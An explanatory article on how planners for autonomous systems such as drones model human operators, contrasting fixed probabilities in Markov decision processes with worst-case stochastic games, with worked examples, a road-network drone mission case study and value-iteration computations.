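# Human operators as nondeterminism in the planning of autonomous systems

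## Background: planning when chance, a machine and a person all make choices

In planning for autonomous systems, treating a human operator as nondeterminism means listing the decisions the operator may take without assigning them probabilities. The operator supervises the system and may decide some of its moves. The planner is a program that computes, before a mission starts, how the system should act in each situation. If the designers know how often an operator picks each option, they can model the operator as a source of chance with known odds, as they would the weather. If they don't know, or would rather not rely on those frequencies, they can leave the operator's decisions open and have the planner look for a plan that works whatever the operator does.

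Both approaches belong to formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of systems from mathematical models. A model with three states is enough to introduce the few concepts the approaches share.

### States, actions, strategies and costs

Suppose a drone has to fly from A to C, and a possible stopover, B, lies off to one side. A *state* describes everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, which here is the drone's position: A, B or C. An *action* is a move available in a state. At A, the drone can fly directly to C or fly to B. The direct flight takes 60 units of time and reaches C with probability 1/2; otherwise the wind forces the drone back to A. The flight to B takes 50 units and always succeeds, as does the flight from B to C, which takes another 50. An action's *transition probabilities* are the chances of reaching each possible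 next state, and they add up to 1. For the direct flight they are 1/2 for C and 1/2 for A, while each leg of the route through B reaches its destination with probability 1.

A *strategy* is a rule that maps every history so far to an action, or to probabilities for choosing among the actions. One strategy for the drone is to try the direct flight until it succeeds. If x is the average time this takes, then x = 60 + x/2, because the first attempt takes 60 and with probability ½ the drone ends up back at A with x still to go. This gives x = 120. Flying by way of B always takes 100. A strategy can also use memory. For example, trying the direct flight once and then going by way of B if it fails takes 60 + 100/2 = 110 on average. A strategy can also choose at random. If the drone picks between the two routes by a coin toss at each visit to A, then x = ½(60 + x/2) + ½ · 100, which gives about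 107.

Each of these averages is an *expected total cost*. It is calculated by adding up the costs along each possible course of the mission, multiplying each total by the probability of that course, and summing the results. If every leg has a positive cost, a strategy with any chance of flying forever has an infinite expected total cost.

Using memory or randomisation did not bring the expected cost below 100, and this does not depend on the particular numbers. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* that, for the expected cost of reaching a target, it is enough to search among strategies that depend only on the current state and never randomise. Which of those is best depends on the probabilities. If the direct flight succeeded with probability p, its expected cost would be 60/p, so it would beat the stopover if p were above 0.6.

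In a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, one decision-maker picks actions and chance determines their outcomes. An MDP consists of a set of states S, an initial state, a set of actions A, and a function δ that gives, for each state s and each action a available there, a probability distribution δ(s, a) over the next states. A cost function r(s, a) gives the cost of taking action a in state s. A strategy σ maps each finite path s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ … sₙ to a probability distribution over the actions available in sₙ. Its expected total cost is the expectation of r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … over the paths that σ and δ generate. The model lists the actions available in each state but assigns them no probabilities, and this unresolved choice is called *nondeterminism*. Fixing σ resolves it and turns the MDP into a *Markov chain*, in which chance alone drives the process.

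### A second decision-maker

Suppose a human operator at B now decides whether the drone goes straight on to C for 50 units, as before, or takes a longer road for 100. The model then has two decision-makers. The drone chooses at A, the operator chooses at B, and the mission ends at C. This is a *turn-based stochastic game*. It is defined like an MDP, except that the states S are divided into a set S₁ where Player 1 chooses and a set S₂ where Player 2 chooses. Each player has a separate strategy, which covers only the histories that end in that player's states. Lloyd Shapley was the first to study such games, in a version that discounts later costs, according to *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* (2010).

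With one plain choice for each side at each state, the example has four outcomes. The entries are expected total costs.

| | Operator sends it straight on | Operator sends it round |
|---|---|---|
| Drone flies direct | 120 | 120 |
| Drone flies by way of B | 100 | 150 |

If the operator's strategy is fixed, say at "always round", only the right-hand column remains. The drone still has a choice and chance still affects the outcome, so this is an ordinary MDP, with the direct flight as its best strategy. If the drone's strategy is fixed at "by way of B" instead, only the bottom row remains. That is also an MDP, but only the operator has a choice in it. Fixing both strategies leaves a single cell, which is a Markov chain. The same holds for every game of this type, as *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) sets out, though if the fixed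 strategy relies on memory, the states of the remaining MDP have to include that memory. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) defines an MDP as a stochastic game with one player and a Markov chain as a stochastic game with none.

An operator with known habits can be modelled by giving their decisions fixed probabilities. This fixes Player 2's strategy in advance, which turns the game back into an MDP. For example, if the operator sends the drone round with probability q, the route through B has an expected cost of 100 + 50q, and the drone should take it when q is below 0.4.

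### Who settles an open choice

An open choice in a model can represent a decision that the planner will make, in which case the planner can pick the best option. It can also represent a decision that somebody else will make, and then the planner has to allow for every option.

Formal methods have a standard task for each reading. *Synthesis* looks for a strategy that meets a requirement. *Verification* of an MDP, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues define it, checks whether the requirement holds under all strategies. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that a failed verification produces a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the requirement, while a successful synthesis produces a strategy ready for use.

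Problems arise when one model leaves both the drone's and the operator's choices open. Suppose a modeller treats the three-state example as an MDP and leaves the choices at A and B open. Synthesis then returns a cost of 100, because the planner makes both choices and sends the drone straight on from B, even though that decision belongs to the operator. Verification returns 150, the highest cost under any strategy, because it assumes the worst choice by both the drone and the operator. Neither number describes a mission in which the drone chooses at A to save time and a person chooses at B for their own reasons.

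One repair is to assign probabilities to every operator decision before synthesis, so that only the planner's choices remain open. The other is to use a game, which specifies which player makes each choice. Synthesis then means determining whether a single strategy for Player 1 meets the requirement against every strategy of Player 2. Player 1 must commit to that strategy without knowing Player 2's.

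### The drone mission

Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues built both repairs for the same mission, monitoring a road network with a drone, in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (2015). A journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems*, followed in 2016. The models are public on the PRISM website under the title *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*. PRISM is a widely used program that computes strategies and expected costs for MDPs, and its extension PRISM-games does the same for stochastic games.

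Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu had already used the map in their 2014 paper *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, for missions with several drones. It has six *waypoints*, w1 to w6, which are the places to photograph. In their version, Feng and colleagues divide the roads between waypoints into steps at nine *road points*, r1 to r9. Each waypoint has eight *angle points* around it, 45 degrees apart, because some targets look better from one side than from another. That makes 6 + 9 + 48 = 63 possible positions. Some of them lie in *restricted zones*, where flight is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone. In the PRISM code, the restricted positions are road point r8, two of the angle points at w3 and one at w5.

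Feng and colleagues note that a mission like this normally takes at least two people, one to fly and one to steer the camera and read the images. They assume that the drone does most of the flying itself, so a single operator can run the camera and judge each image. If the image is bad, the drone circles the waypoint again for another. If it is good, the drone may leave, and at the *checkpoints* (w2, w5 and w6) the operator may also pick its next road. At the other three waypoints, and at every road point, the drone chooses.

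The connections below come from the PRISM code. A *leg* is one step between neighbouring points.

| From | Who picks the road | Options, with the waypoint at the far end |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | drone | r1, r2, then w6 (3 legs); r9, then w2 (2 legs) |
| w2 | operator | r5, r4, then w5 (3 legs); r6, then w3 (2 legs); r7, r8, then w6 (3 legs, restricted); r9, then w1 (2 legs) |
| w3 | drone | r6, then w2 (2 legs); w4 (1 leg) |
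| w4 | drone | w3 (1 leg); w5 (1 leg) |
| w5 | operator | r3, then w6 (2 legs); r4, r5, then w2 (3 legs); w4 (1 leg) |
| w6 | operator | r2, r1, then w1 (3 legs); r3, then w5 (2 legs); r8, r7, then w2 (3 legs, restricted) |

The operator's choice determines only the first leg. Every connection runs both ways, so a drone that the operator sends from w6 to r3 can then fly back to w6.

A leg takes 60 time units, and each repeated loiter, an extra circle for a new image, takes 10. Feng and colleagues do not tie the unit to a clock, but the earlier map had a time step of 60 seconds, enough to cover 1.5 km at the assumed top speed of 90 km/h, so a time unit can reasonably be read as a second. The study also measures fuel, which is one unit per leg and zero for loitering, and risk, which is the expected number of visits to restricted zones.

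Chance enters mainly through the images. Before each one, the operator's workload is low or high with probability 1/2, and the workload determines the probability that the image is good. In the most common setting, this probability is 0.9 for low workload and 0.8 for high, invented figures that follow general trends in research on human performance. A single image is then good with probability 0.85, so the drone needs 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.18 repeats per waypoint on average, which adds a wait of about 1.8 time units. After a set number of images the operator tires, and both probabilities are multiplied by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.7, the chance of a good image falls to 0.595 and the average wait rises to 6.8 units. Even that is short compared with a leg of 60 units, so mission time depends mostly on the roads.

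In the MDP version, the operator picks roads with fixed probabilities. For w2, the PRISM code has an adjustable probability of taking the restricted road through r7 and divides the remaining probability equally among the other three roads. It treats r8 at w6 the same way. At w5, each of the three options has probability 1/3.

Feng and colleagues use a small mission to show how such habits change the best plan. The mission is to start at w1, visit w2 and w6, and use as little fuel as possible. For an operator who always picks r7 at w2, the best route is w1, r9, w2, r7, r8, w6, which takes 5 legs and passes through the restricted zone. For a cautious operator, who always picks r5 at w2 and r2 at w6, the best route goes to w6 first, then back through w1 to w2, and takes 8 legs.

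The table also contains a 7-leg route for this cautious operator (w1, r9, w2, r5, r4, w5, r3, w6), but it works only if the operator picks r3 at w5, which has probability 1/3 in the code. After either of the other picks, the drone can be back at w5 in 2 legs and ask again. The expected number of legs from w5 to w6, y, therefore satisfies y = 2 + (2/3)y, which gives y = 6. Adding the 5 legs from w1 to w5 gives an expected total of 11, so the certain 8-leg route is better. The 5-leg route takes 300 time units and the 8-leg route 480, plus a few units for repeated images.

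The game version has no probabilities for the individual roads. At a checkpoint, the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone with a set probability, called the delegation probability, and otherwise may pick any road in the table. The operator also chooses the angle at which the drone leaves a waypoint, which is random in the MDP version. Images work as they do in the MDP version, except that an apparent typo in the published game code makes both possible outcomes of an image "good" when the operator is tired and under high workload. This shortens the waits, so anyone who reruns the model with a tired operator should correct the line first. The map and the costs per leg and per loiter are the same in both versions.

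## Why planners leave the operator's choices open

The game version of the drone mission assigns no probabilities to the operator's road choices. Feng and colleagues give three reasons. A distribution over an operator's choices may be difficult to obtain, and nobody can make the operator follow it. Operators also sometimes retask a drone because of events that nobody modelled, and a model should allow for this. All three are reasons to distrust assigned probabilities, and their importance depends on how much harm a wrong probability would do.

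### A shortcut that depends on the operator

Suppose a drone can take a safe road that costs 5 or a shortcut where the operator decides whether to let it through. The shortcut costs 3 if the operator lets the drone through and 20 if the operator sends it around.

A modeller who leaves that decision open in an MDP gets a cost of 3, because the planner makes the operator's decision along with its own (*favourable resolution*), as in the three-state example. In the drone mission, the same mistake would produce the 5-leg route from w1 through w2 to w6, because the planner would pick r7 at w2 for the operator. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (2016), a case study of a robot and a person moving on the same grid, calls the robot's open choices *controllable* and the person's *uncontrollable*, and uses a game to distinguish them.

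Suppose the modeller estimates that the operator sends the drone round with probability q. The shortcut then costs 3(1 − q) + 20q = 3 + 17q on average. At q = 10%, that is 4.7, so the planner takes the shortcut. If the operator actually sends the drone round half the time, the average cost is 11.5, more than twice that of the safe road. The two roads cost the same when 3 + 17q = 5, so q = 2/17, or about 11.8%. A worst-case planner compares the safe road's cost of 5 with the shortcut's worst case of 20 and takes the safe road.

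| How the model treats the operator | Computed cost of the shortcut | Road the drone takes | Average cost if the true chance of the detour is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice left open in an MDP | 3 | shortcut | 11.5 |
| 10% chance of the detour | 4.7 | shortcut | 11.5 |
| 50% chance of the detour | 11.5 | safe road | 5 |
| Choice left open in a game | 20 | safe road | 5 |

With these values, planning for the worst case adds just 2 to the plan's cost (5 instead of 3), and only if the operator never orders the detour. Relying on the 10% estimate adds 15 (20 instead of 5) if the operator always orders it.

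Different costs reverse this conclusion. If the safe road costs 15, the break-even chance rises to 12/17, or about 71%. If the operator orders the detour 10% of the time, the shortcut costs 4.7 on average, while the worst-case planner still takes the safe road at a cost of 15. A rough estimate is enough here, because any value from 0 to 70% favors the shortcut. An inaccurate estimate of the operator's habits can therefore be useful as long as it falls on the right side of the break-even point, which is much easier to achieve for some missions than for others.

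### What a probability assumes

*Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* (LaValle, 2020) describes the same two ways for a robot to plan against "nature", LaValle's name for whatever else affects the outcome. Let L(u, θ) be the cost when the robot takes action u and nature takes action θ. Under a nondeterministic model, the robot knows only which actions nature could take, so a reasonable rule is to choose the u with the smallest worst-case cost, max L(u, θ) over all θ. Under a probabilistic model, there is enough data to estimate the probability P(θ) of each of nature's actions, and the robot chooses the u with the smallest average cost, Σ L(u, θ)P(θ).

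The second rule needs good data about the past, and LaValle points out that it also assumes nature will keep choosing in the same way. In his example, the robot and nature each have three actions. The robot's best choice is its second action when nature's probabilities are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, but its first when they are 1/10, 4/5 and 1/10. The first action is also the best choice under worst-case analysis, whatever the probabilities are.

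He warns against filling a gap in the data by calling all of nature's actions equally likely. The shortcut example shows one reason. If the modeller lists two options, "let through" and "send round", equal odds give a 50% chance of the detour, and the drone stays on the safe road. If the modeller instead lists nine ways of letting the drone through and one detour, the chance of the detour falls to 10% and the drone takes the shortcut, even though nothing about the operator has changed.

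In the drone mission, the equal odds at w5 are an assumption of this kind, and they made the 8-leg route the best plan for the cautious operator. If the operator instead picks r3 at w5 with probability c, the route through w5 takes 5 + 2/c legs on average, which is shorter than the 8-leg route when c is above 2/3.

### Getting the numbers

Feng and colleagues suggest measuring operators by taking statistics from training logs and by using *cognitive task analysis*, a family of methods for finding out how experienced people make decisions at work. The results could go into a library of habits sorted by type of checkpoint. In their example, a given operator at a three-way crossing with a bridge might choose the bridge half the time. A planner would look up the nearest match for each checkpoint on a new map. In 2015 the library was hypothetical, and they had no data on a real operator.

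Such a library would need more data the closer the estimate lies to the break-even point. For the shortcut with the safe road at 5, the estimate of 10% is about 1.8 percentage points below the break-even point of 2/17. The standard error of a proportion near 10% is 0.3/√n after n independent observations, so it would take 1,156 observations for the gap to equal two standard errors. With the safe road at 15, a few dozen would be plenty.

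Those figures cover one decision in one situation. If the operator's choice depends on what the drone has just done, the modeller needs a separate distribution for each drone action, and LaValle notes that each requires many independent trials. Accounting for fatigue, weather and the state of the mission divides the data further.

Pooling data from different operators can produce a success rate that is correct overall but wrong for each of them. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a robot that can head for a destination worth 100 or one worth 10. The better destination lies beyond icy ground that an expert operator can cross and an apprentice can't. Each type is on duty half the time. In a model that pools the two, the chance of crossing the ice safely is about 50%, and the robot always settles for the 10. If the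 model includes which operator is on duty, the robot goes to the better destination whenever the expert is there, for an average of 55 before subtracting a penalty for the operator's time.

Muvvala, Wells and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains*, raise a more basic objection. In a Markov chain, the chance of a person's next move depends only on the current state, but people have aims and act on them. They illustrate this with a robot that plays tic-tac-toe against a person. Either player may accidentally put a marker in the wrong cell, and a frequency describes such slips well. It doesn't describe the person's choice of cell well, because the person is trying to win and the robot doesn't know how skilled they are. Their stochastic game therefore assigns probabilities to the slips but not to the person's choice of cell.

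Muvvala and colleagues also object to modelling a person as a pure adversary. They argue that this makes the robot overly conservative and competitive, and limits the tasks for which a planner can guarantee completion. Feng and colleagues consider the competitive interpretation appropriate when the designers cannot or will not restrict what the operator does, but they do not claim that operators are hostile.

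### When the operator departs from the habit

Even a well-measured distribution describes only what an operator did under past conditions. In the small mission to w2 and w6, the cautious operator gets the 8-unit plan that avoids the restricted zone. A second operator, who picks r7 at w2 and r3 at w6, gets the 5-unit plan that crosses it. Feng and colleagues present this as an advantage of knowing the operator, since each person gets a plan that suits them.

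The road map lets us work out what happens if the two plans are swapped. Suppose the cautious operator is in charge of the drone with the 5-unit plan. The drone reaches w2, and the operator sends it to r5. Under the assumed habits, turning back to w2 and leaving again through r7 would bring it to w6 in 4 legs, while carrying on to w5 would take 7 on average, so the drone turns back. The operator picks r5 again, and the drone shuttles between w2 and r5 and never finishes. A real person would presumably break the loop after a round or two, but would be departing from the habit by doing so.

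The opposite error does less harm. A drone with the 8-unit plan flies to w6 first, expecting the operator to pick r2, but the second operator picks r3. The drone then continues through w5 and completes the mission in 9.5 legs on average, compared with 5 under the right plan. Both calculations use the code's equal odds at w5 and assume the drone never revises its estimate of the operator. An error in the assumed habits can therefore add a few legs or prevent the mission from ending, and its effect is hard to guess from its size.

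A planner can use odds for the wind without enforcing them, because the drone's plan has no effect on the wind. An operator's odds are harder to enforce, because the operator watches the drone and may respond to what it does. That response may also be based on a misunderstanding, since *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) notes that an operator can have an incomplete or inaccurate picture of how the robot decides. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress that formal guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system. A guarantee for a plan built on fixed odds therefore no longer holds if the operator's real odds differ. As a middle course, a model can allow a set of distributions, which a later section discusses.

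Retasking makes the problem worse, because operators tend to make unusual choices when circumstances are unusual. Suppose the training logs show that an operator at w2 takes the road towards w3 a quarter of the time. On the day of the mission, the operator hears that a vehicle has just arrived at w3. The probability of taking that road is now close to 1, but the model has no state for "vehicle reported at w3" that would explain the change. A person is in charge of the checkpoint partly because they may have information the planner lacks, and past frequencies are least reliable when that information matters.

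Leaving the choice open only partly solves this problem. A game covers every road the designers have listed, whatever the operator's reason for choosing it. But the designers still have to list the options, and neither the game nor the MDP covers an order outside that list, such as an order to photograph a seventh site that isn't on the map or to abandon the mission and come home.

### Where probabilities work better

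The argument for leaving choices open applies to operators' decisions, but much of what operators contribute is performance, such as getting a sharp image or steering a robot arm without dropping anything. Operators don't decide to take a blurred photograph because of something they know. They also repeat such tasks many times under similar conditions, which provides data for estimating probabilities. Feng and colleagues keep probabilities for image quality even in their game.

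A worst-case model is not useful for some questions. In *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014), the planner decides when a robot arm should request human help. The arm moves small and large objects from a table into a box. Working alone, it succeeds in 85% of attempts on small objects and 50% on large ones. When a person operates it remotely, the rates are 95% and 75%. The person can take over only while paying attention, so the model includes a second MDP for the operator's cognitive state, either "no attention" or "full attention". The robot's requests change that state with known probabilities, and each step adds a penalty for human effort, 10 if the operator ends up attentive and 5 otherwise.

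The planner looks for strategies that can't improve the chance of completing the task without demanding more effort, or save effort without lowering that chance. Now suppose the operator's response were open, as in a game. The worst operator ignores every request, so asking has a cost and no guaranteed benefit, and the planner would never ask. Help from people is valuable because they usually respond, and "usually" is a statement about probabilities. Fu and Topcu take the operator model as given and suggest statistical learning as a way to get one. They also acknowledge that no model captures every aspect of an operator's cognitive state. (One transition in their example contains a slip: they multiply 0.75 by 0.85 and print 0.7225, which is 0.85 squared. The correct product is 0.6375.)

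Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, need probabilities for another reason, which is to describe the user's behaviour so that they can measure how far the system departs from it. In their example, a user steers a wheelchair towards an exit while a robot vacuum cleaner moves about the room. The system combines the user's commands with its own to keep the wheelchair safe while staying as close as possible to what the user intends. Cubuktepe and colleagues asked people to perform the task in a simulator, then applied *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from a person's recorded actions what they seem to be trying to achieve. The result is a randomised strategy, with a probability for each command in each state.

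The randomness accounts for the user's uncertainty and for imperfect interfaces, such as those that read commands from brain signals. It also makes it possible to combine commands, because a 70% chance of "up" and a 30% chance of "right" is well defined even though no single command lies halfway between them. If the user's choices were left entirely open, there would be no typical user behaviour for the system to stay close to.

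### Inferring the operator's condition during the mission

A fixed distribution doesn't change when the operator turns out to be more tired or less skilled than expected. In *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, Costen, Rigter and colleagues (2022) therefore treat the operator's condition as a hidden state. The system can't observe this condition directly, so it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible condition, and updates it from results.

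One of their tests adapts the drone mission. At each step the system chooses whether a person or an automatic controller is in charge, and the drone has to get a good photograph at each of four waypoints. An alert person succeeds with probability 0.9 and a tired one with 0.3, while the automatic controller succeeds with 0.6. Suppose the system currently gives a 1/8 chance that the person is tired, and a photograph comes out badly. A tired person takes a bad photograph with probability 0.7 and an alert one with 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the chance of tiredness becomes

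(1/8 × 0.7) / (1/8 × 0.7 + 7/8 × 0.1) = 1/2.

After one bad photograph, the person's next would be good with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the automatic controller's. After a second bad photograph, the system would choose the controller. The full calculation also allows for people becoming more tired the longer they are in charge.

Costen and colleagues deliberately gave the planner a wrong fatigue model. It assumed a probability of 1/2 that the operator would be tired after seven tasks, but the simulated operator reached that probability after anywhere from 1 to 13. They compared updating the model with a fixed rule from the 2016 version of the drone study, in which the operator tires after a set number of steps. When the simulated operator tired sooner than assumed, the drone used much more fuel with the fixed rule than with updating, which kept fuel use closer to that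 with a correct model.

A similar result appeared in the computer game Angry Birds, where the system chose who would take each shot. Performance did not differ noticeably whether the system started with a 50% estimate that the player was skilled or with the correct estimate.

These results partly address the objection that distributions are hard to obtain, since a planner can begin with a poor estimate and correct it. But the tests favored the method in two ways. Software simulated every human operator, including the strong and weak Angry Birds players. The initial estimates were also wrong only about how soon the operator tired or how common skilled players were, while the profiles themselves were accurate, which Costen and colleagues state as an assumption. If an operator fit none of the profiles, the system would have to choose among wrong descriptions. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief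 and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) makes the related point that planners that infer a person's hidden goal need simplifying assumptions about what the goals can be.

### Learned models and their errors

Recent work relies more on models learned from data. *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026) describes a robot that works alongside a person and uses a learned model of what that person can do to foresee failures and prevent or repair them. It clearly outperformed the methods it was compared with, but it has not yet been tested on a physical robot. Predicting what people will do remains difficult. The survey *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) considers many multi-agent planning methods unsuitable for work with people because people are so unpredictable. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026)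 still lists accurate real-time prediction of human intentions among the field's limitations.

A learned model can match people closely on one measure and still behave very differently from them. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) fitted driver models to recordings from German motorways. A neural network trained to copy drivers' actions came closest to the real distributions of speed, acceleration, distance to the car in front and relative speed, but it had a crash rate of 63% in simulation. Three models built from hand-written driving rules matched those distributions less well, and none had a crash rate above 0.06%.

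Jiang and colleagues then trained automated driving policies by trial and error against each model, and tested every policy against drivers fitted to separate recordings. They did the same for a robot that takes objects from a person's hand. The usual measures of resemblance didn't reliably identify the human model that produced the best policy in either task. In some cases, training against the wrong distribution even gave better results than training against the true one. That can't happen when a planner solves an MDP exactly, because the plan for the true odds performs best on average by definition. But even with exact planning, designers who pick an operator model for its resemblance to recorded behaviour may pick one that leads to a bad plan.

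The break-even calculation suggests why. A model can contain many errors that never affect a decision, while a small error in a single place can change one. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) reports this pattern for planning in general, without a human operator. In one experiment, noise affected a variable that determined which of two goals the agent should head for. Out of 240 runs, 35 ended in a hazard and 8 ran out of time. The model's total prediction error did not indicate which runs would fail.

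The most promising response is to update the model during use. *Adaptive Shared Control* treats the person's strategy as unknown and liable to change, and estimates it from their behaviour as they work. Some systems also limit what they do while their estimates are uncertain. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) assigns a probability to each thing the person might want, and divides control between person and robot according to the entropy of those probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread.

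Both methods suit tasks in which the person gives input continuously, so that evidence builds up within seconds. Checkpoints provide far less evidence, because the operator picks a road only once, at w2 in the 5-unit plan and at w6 in the 8-unit plan. If each mission supplied one observation, collecting the 1,156 needed to settle the shortcut example would take 1,156 missions, and the operator's habits would have to stay the same throughout.

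## What the worst-case guarantee says and how it is computed

A worst-case plan comes with a bound, such as "at most 500 time units on average", that holds whatever the operator decides at the checkpoints, so it requires no record of the operator's habits.

### Winning strategies and the worst-case value

A *specification* is a requirement on the mission, such as an expected time of at most 500. Feng and colleagues call a drone strategy σ₁ *winning* if the specification holds for σ₁ combined with every operator strategy σ₂. In the three-state game where the operator decides at B, the direct flight is winning for "at most 120" because it averages 120 whatever the operator does. No strategy is winning for "at most 110", because the drone can't average less than 120 if the operator always sends it round.

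Because σ₂ can randomise and use memory, the guarantee covers operators who toss a coin or change habits after three blurred images. The drone commits to its strategy first, so the guarantee also covers an operator who has read its program. If the drone randomises, that operator knows the probability of each possible next move but not which one will be drawn.

The *worst-case value* is the smallest expected cost that the drone can guarantee:

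v* = min over σ₁ of max over σ₂ of E(σ₁, σ₂)

Here E(σ₁, σ₂) is the expected total cost when the two sides follow σ₁ and σ₂. Strictly, the minimum and maximum are an infimum and a supremum, since there may be no strategies that attain them. In the three-state game, the direct flight has a worst-case cost of 120 and the route through B has a worst-case cost of 150, so v* = 120.

Suppose the operator commits first. If the operator always sends the drone straight on, the drone's best reply costs 100, and if the operator always sends it round, the best reply costs 120. So the most the operator can force is again 120. This equality is called *determinacy*, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that it holds for turn-based games in which the two sides have directly opposed aims for a single quantity. If the drone plays its best strategy, the operator therefore can't push the cost above v*, even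 by knowing the drone's plan.

Users of PRISM-games write such guarantees as queries. An example from the PRISM documentation is ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ P≥0.84 [F≤3 c=2], which is true if player 1 can ensure, whatever the other players do, a probability of at least 0.84 that the variable c equals 2 within three steps. The player named in the double brackets can also be the human. One query from Kwiatkowska and colleagues is true if a human controller can, with probability at least 0.6, bring a robot to its target without a crash, whatever the robot does.

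A bound on expected cost does little to limit the cost of a single mission. The direct flight costs 120 on average, but with probability 1/8 it fails three times in a row and then costs more than 180. In *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues therefore also allow specifications with a budget, such as "finish at a cost of at most 150 with probability 0.9". The direct flight has the best worst-case average, but it stays within this budget only if one of its first two attempts succeeds, which has probability 3/4. To meet the requirement, the drone should fly by way of B, which never costs more than 150.

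### The min-max equation

To compute v*, the planner assigns a value v(s) to every state s, namely the worst-case expected cost from s to the target. These values satisfy one equation per state:

- v(s) = 0 if s is a target state;
- v(s) = min over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · v(s′) ] if the drone chooses in s;
- v(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · v(s′) ] if the operator chooses in s.

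The sums run over all possible next states s′. Each bracket adds the cost of the next move to the average value of the state that follows. If the operator chose each option with a fixed probability, the maximum would become an average weighted by those probabilities, and the equation would be that of an MDP.

In the three-state game, v(B) = max(50, 100) = 100 and v(A) = min(60 + v(A)/2, 50 + v(B)). The value of A appears on both sides because a failed direct flight returns the drone to A. Such loops are common, and *value iteration* handles them by starting with a guess of zero for every state and repeatedly applying the right-hand sides to update the guesses.

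| Step | Direct flight from A | By way of B | Value at A | Value at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 + 0/2 = 60 | 50 + 0 = 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 + 50/2 = 85 | 50 + 100 = 150 | 85 | 100 |
| 3 | 60 + 85/2 = 102.5 | 150 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 4 | 60 + 102.5/2 = 111.25 | 150 | 111.25 | 100 |
| 5 | 60 + 111.25/2 ≈ 115.6 | 150 | 115.6 | 100 |

The values after k steps are the worst-case costs of the first k moves alone. After one step, flying to B looks better because it uses 50 units, compared with 60 for the direct flight, and the operator's decision hasn't been counted yet. From step 2 on, the direct flight is better. The value at A then approaches 120 without reaching it, and the remaining gap halves at each step.

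### Knowing when to stop

Because the values rise from below, a planner that stops too early understates the worst case. Chen and colleagues' tool stops when no value changes by more than a chosen threshold from one step to the next. This works well in the table because the last change always equals the remaining error.

This stopping rule can also leave a large error. Suppose there is no stopover, and the direct flight succeeds only once in 100 attempts, so its true expected cost is 6,000. Each step removes 1% of the remaining error, so the error left is always 99 times the last change. With a threshold of 1, value iteration stops after 409 steps at about 5,902.

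*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* gives a remedy using both players' strategies. At each step, the planner records the minimizing or maximizing action in each state. It then fixes the drone's choices and solves the remaining MDP for the highest cost the operator can cause. The drone can guarantee that the cost won't exceed this value, so it is an upper bound on v*. Fixing the operator's choices instead and solving for the lowest cost the drone can achieve gives a lower bound.

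At step 1 of the table, the drone chooses B and the operator chooses the long road, which gives an upper bound of 150 and a lower bound of 120. At step 2, the drone switches to the direct flight and both bounds equal 120, so the planner has the exact answer even though the value at A is still 85. Even when the bounds have not met, the upper bound is a sound guarantee for the strategy that produced it.

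Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, study the same problem for games in which both players choose simultaneously. They note that value iteration outperforms the alternatives in practice and that more tools implement it than any other method.

### Simple strategies and hard games

The guarantee covers operators with perfect memory, but the planner doesn't have to search through strategies that use memory. As in an MDP, each side has an optimal strategy for expected cost that depends only on the current state (*memoryless*) and never randomises (*deterministic*), because a choice that is best on one visit to a state stays best on later visits.

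For the drone, that state has to include details such as which waypoints it has already photographed and how many images the operator has taken. If the state were only the drone's position, the operator would have 4 roads to choose from at w2 and 3 each at w5 and w6, giving 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 memoryless deterministic rules for picking roads. The full state gives far more, but still a finite number. More complicated requirements, such as visiting places in a set order or returning to a base repeatedly, can need memory, which planners usually handle by adding a record of progress to the state.

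Memoryless strategies also place the problem in the class NP ∩ coNP, which contains the problems whose yes and no answers both have short, quickly checkable proofs. If the question is whether the worst-case value is at most 120, a drone strategy can prove that the answer is yes, and an operator strategy can prove that it is no. Fixing either strategy turns the game into an MDP, which a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Finding a proof is harder than checking one, and whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for these games is a long-standing open question. (The 2010 result on strongly polynomial strategy iteration applies to games that discount later costs at a fixed rate.) Value iteration can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

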